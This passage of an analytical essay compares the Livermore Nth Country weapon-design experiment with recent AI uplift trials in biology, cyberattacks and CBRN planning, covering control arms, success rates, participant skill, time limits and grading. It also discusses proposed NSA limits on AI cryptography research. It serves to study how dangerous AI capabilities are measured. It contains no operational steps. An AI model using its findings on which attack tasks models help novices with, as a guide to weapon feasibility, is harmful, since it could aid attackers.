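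The National Security Agency was also considering permanent rules, according to two people cited in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that these could require security clearances for sensitive research and limit what commercial users do with AI models. Constantin adds that the agency might see findings first. Mathematicians at AI companies might then need clearances for their own ideas, as Livermore's designers did.

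The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few companies (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). Geller reports that industry figures and independent experts think controls would harm national security (*AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, 2026).

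Goldwasser's argument is the sceptical reading of the Nth Country Experiment, and the joint statement supports it. Two companies found weaknesses independently, and by announcing this they told everyone else that the weaknesses existed. But both companies have some of the world's best models and a great deal of computing power, so their success does not show that a less capable group would soon do the same.

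There is still a good case for keeping the details of an attack secret for a time. A cryptographic attack is closer to a finished weapon than a bomb design is, since whoever has it may need only enough computing power to use it. Delay also gives organisations time to move to the new encryption standards. A pause in research is harder to justify. It would prevent China from stealing discoveries that American companies had not yet made, but it would also leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that somebody else might find first.

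## What does it teach designers of AI uplift studies?

An uplift study compares people who have an AI model with people who do not. The Nth Country Experiment corresponds to only the control arm, the group that does the task without the model and supplies the baseline.

Designers of uplift studies do not seem to have borrowed from the Nth Country Experiment. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) compares ten earlier studies with its own and does not mention the experiment. The other major uplift papers do not appear to cite it either. Any lessons therefore come from comparing the two kinds of research.

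Without a baseline, researchers can easily credit a model with things its users could have done anyway. If a model had helped Dobson, Pipkorn and Selden reach the same design, an observer with no control arm might have called the model dangerous, but Livermore's result shows that the three could succeed without it. Any uplift would have been in speed or quality. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that few or none of the controls should be able to complete a good test task. Designing a bomb on paper may therefore be a bad test for skilled physicists with unlimited time, though a one-year deadline would make it a better one.

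### One success in one attempt

A baseline also needs a success rate, and the experiment barely provides one. The three designers worked together, so they count as one attempt. Even if one accepts the laboratory's verdict that they succeeded, a single success shows only that success is possible, with little indication of how often to expect it.

A single team's success would be surprising at the usual 5 per cent level only if the true success rate of such teams were below 5 per cent. The exact one-sided 95 per cent lower bound on that rate is therefore 5 per cent, so Livermore's result is statistically compatible with nine out of ten such teams failing. If the laboratory had run five separate teams and all had succeeded, the bound would have risen to about 55 per cent, because 0.55⁵ is roughly 0.05.

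The true success rate is probably well above 5 per cent, given how many countries succeeded with their first fission test, but that evidence comes from outside the experiment. Showing that success is possible may be enough for an argument about secrecy, but an uplift study needs the success rate, because it has to subtract the rate without AI from the rate with AI.

### Two trials with different answers

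The early uplift studies had people write plans. In 2024 the research institute RAND compared 15 small teams in a study that used unnamed models from 2023. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 people, half of them biologists with PhDs, and reported the results in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (an LLM is a large language model, the kind of AI used in all these trials). According to Gupta and colleagues, neither study found a statistically significant effect.

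The best evidence on physical skill comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Between June and August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt tasks that model how a virologist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and training only in safety. Participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

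The main measure was whether someone completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent) did so. The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the completion rate by as much as three quarters or multiplied it by as much as 2.6.

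This null result is only weak evidence that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. Experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12 and 27 per cent. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

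The less demanding measures favour AI slightly. In the cell task, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimate that AI makes success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but a modest benefit still seems more likely than none.

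*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, February 2026) reported a much more striking result, from work done entirely on computers. The researchers gave 57 novices eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Adjusted accuracy was about 5 per cent for novices with only the internet and just over 17 per cent for those with AI, or about 3.4 times as high. The paper puts the increase in accuracy at 4.16 times (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but it labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, so 4.16 is probably a ratio of odds, not of accuracies, though the effect is large either way.

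Experts had taken four of the problem sets without AI, with 15 to 30 minutes per question, and novices with AI outscored them on three. But the models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so part of this uplift is the models' own performance, passed on by the novices. In physical laboratory work, a novice can't just copy down a model's answer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, likewise suggests that uplift may be substantially greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. The sample is also smaller than it sounds, because only ten people worked on six of the eight problem sets.

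The exception among the eight was a long virology task in which the researchers gave every participant the key published paper. The AI group had no advantage there, scoring 0.53 against 0.58 for the control arm. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because participants no longer needed to search for the paper. Part of a prompt was missing and some models refused to help, so the result is shaky. But Livermore's designers spent much of their early time in the library, and a model that finds the right paper at once could have saved them a good deal of it. Giving the control arm a reading list sets a much tougher baseline than giving it a search engine.

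### Smaller and narrower trials

Romero-Severson and colleagues ran a pilot at Los Alamos with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five with AI completed a routine bacterial experiment on their first attempt, compared with one of the five with the internet. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. After second attempts, the paper reports four successes in the AI group and three in the internet group, although its own description implies only two in the internet group.

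*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger trial on hacking, which RAND ran for the UK AI Security Institute. In the trial, 157 people attempted three simulated attacks, each a chain of steps. Most estimates of uplift were not statistically significant, and nearly everyone failed the harder attacks with or without AI. On the easiest attack, AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among technical participants.

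In November 2026 the AI company Reflection published a trial of its Beam model in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Twenty novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a historical pandemic virus, ten of them with Beam and ten with a rival model, Kimi K3. Seventeen of the 20 scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person's score of 56 made up about 85 per cent of the Kimi group's total. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, although it had no internet-only group to compare them with. Such a control group is essential when people with AI succeed, but its absence weakens Reflection's conclusion less here because scores could not go below zero. If almost everyone with a model scores zero, the model cannot have helped them much.

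Gupta and colleagues' own trial, for Amazon, is the largest, with 527 usable participants planning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. They found material uplift only for radiological attacks, and say later safeguards removed it. The nuclear part was almost the opposite of Livermore's experiment. Participants had to plan how to acquire fissile material and smuggle it across a border, which Livermore had left out, but did not have to design a weapon.

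| Study | Participants | Comparison | What they had to produce | Models tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | One team of three physicists | None | Weapon design on paper | None |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Internet only | Physical samples | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5, o3, o4-mini, GPT-4.5; later GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Internet only | Answers and computer designs | o3, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and others |
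| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 novices | Internet only | Physical samples | ChatGPT o1 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | 157 people of varied skill | No AI | Completed cyberattack exercises | o3, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Reflection | 20 novices | Another AI model | Written plan | Beam, Kimi K3 |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 novices | Internet only | Written plan | An unnamed pre-release model |

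Stronger models now exist, so the results are better read as a record of how much AI helped novices in 2025 and 2026 than as a limit on how much it can help them.

### Novices or skilled people

Livermore wanted people who were good at physics and ignorant of weapons. Designers of most uplift studies want people who also lack strong skills in the relevant science. Gupta and colleagues give two reasons for excluding skilled participants: such people can already plan or carry out attacks without a model, and developers' safety policies mostly focus on whether a model creates new attackers.

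Livermore's designers are a counterexample to the first reason. They were skilled but still needed three man-years to turn their general ability into a design. A model that cut this to three months would matter a great deal, and a trial restricted to novices would not detect the speedup.

*LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that experts will get dangerous help from AI before novices do, because they know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. If so, policymakers who wait for novices to succeed will be warned late. One reader replied that novices are far more numerous. If one person in a million wants to commit mass murder, there are about 300 such people in the United States, but on average only 0.2 among the country's 200,000 or so biology PhDs. The author answered that this underrates the danger from experts, and pointed to the graduates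 in the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo.

Who to test depends on the threat. It makes sense to test novices when the concern is a lone attacker. A state or a well-funded group can recruit, so for that threat it is better to test able scientists from a neighbouring field, as Livermore did. Existing trials include few such people. The small difference between skill levels in the RAND cyber trial comes from the easiest task, so it does not show that skilled people gain less in general.

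Skilled people are harder to study because they vary so much. The forum post suggests a crossover design, in which each expert does one task with AI and a matched task without it, so that everyone serves as their own control. This could work for tasks that take days, but not for the Livermore experiment, because someone who has spent years learning to design a bomb cannot unlearn it.

### Hours or years

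Livermore's three man-years, including paperwork, come to about 6,000 hours at 2,000 hours a year. Hong and colleagues' participants had at most 156 hours each, and Reflection's had five. Short trials may underestimate what people can do both with and without AI, and nobody knows which group would gain more from extra time. AI might help people start quickly and then stop helping, or it might keep them from giving up. In the cyber trial, novices gained most on the early questions, which hints at the first possibility.

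The deadline can also determine a study's main result. Livermore's team would have failed under its original one-year limit, and some of Hong and colleagues' participants might have finished if given a ninth or tenth week. Researchers learn more by recording when people pass each stage than by counting who has finished by the last day. Hong and colleagues set their main milestones in advance, while Livermore's designers defined their three levels of understanding only afterwards.

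By the end of a three-year uplift trial, the models being tested would be out of date. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, a co-author of the wet-laboratory trial recalls that four new frontier models came out while it was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. The co-author proposes running such trials about every six months, and starting now to pilot the harder ones with teams of experts. The co-author also values the first trial because it measured how well novices do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. That measurement should stay useful for longer than the result for any particular model.

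### Written instructions and laboratory skill

The Livermore experiment and the planning trials both tested only work on paper. How much this matters depends on how much tacit knowledge is needed to build a weapon. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce contagious viruses. From these cases they identify what a technical project needs to succeed, and argue that a model can put it into words. They also questioned three 2024 models, Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that they gave accurate guidance for recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They conclude that models can already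 guide motivated users in developing biological weapons.

The wet-laboratory trial counts against this conclusion, at least for novices. Its participants had newer models with the safety filters switched off, and 73 of 77 still failed. They also had an easier task than an attacker would. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial team's own account, notes that people generally consider the trial's virus simpler to build than influenza.

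But the trial gives some support to Brent and McKelvey's view of tacit knowledge. Growing cells depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether the cells are healthy, which scientists traditionally learn from a mentor. More than half of the internet group succeeded without a mentor, far more than the researchers had expected, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Participants did much worse at assembling DNA, where 16 per cent of the AI group and 18 per cent of the internet group succeeded. That task required the right sequences and reagents, and the models often got them wrong. So some of the failures came from incorrect written information rather than poor technique, and better models could fix that without teaching anyone tacit knowledge.

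The five people who finished with only the internet are the closest parallel in biology to the Livermore team. They too had no expert teacher, and someone else had supplied the materials.

### Sources, hints and graders

Livermore's designers kept track of their own sources and possible leaks. Hong and colleagues instead recorded searches and AI conversations automatically, and blocked AI tools for the control arm. Even so, four of the arm's 76 members admitted to using AI occasionally to study, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions. In Zhang and colleagues' study, a few participants found some of the test questions online.

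A control arm can also be too restricted to be realistic. The wet-laboratory trial blocked email and let participants read forums but not post on them. The forum post argues that a real attacker would ask people for help, and suggests giving both groups every realistic tool except the AI, which only one group would get. Livermore's rules on unclassified sources came closer to allowing every realistic tool.

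Human helpers can also distort the results. At Los Alamos, experts stepped in when participants got stuck, so Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against treating the success rates as ground truth. At Livermore, staff could answer only what the designers had asked, and only in writing. That is a better model, though it slowed the designers down. Graders can add expertise too, if they mentally fix a plan as they read it. Gupta and colleagues told their graders not to supply missing details and hid which plans came from people with AI. Livermore's reviewers, by contrast, had only one design to judge and knew where it came from.

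### Dangerous results

The wet-laboratory researchers avoided much of the secrecy problem by using a harmless virus. They could publish their success criteria and numbers, but readers must guess how well the result applies to a dangerous virus. Reflection asked about a real pandemic virus and left several key indicators out of its grading rubric so that the rubric would not be hazardous. A high score would therefore not have meant that a plan was complete.

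Livermore tested whether people could design an actual nuclear weapon, but secrecy has kept outsiders from checking its conclusion. If a future trial has to keep its results secret, its organisers could at least publish the definition of success before it starts and have outside graders announce whether anyone met it.
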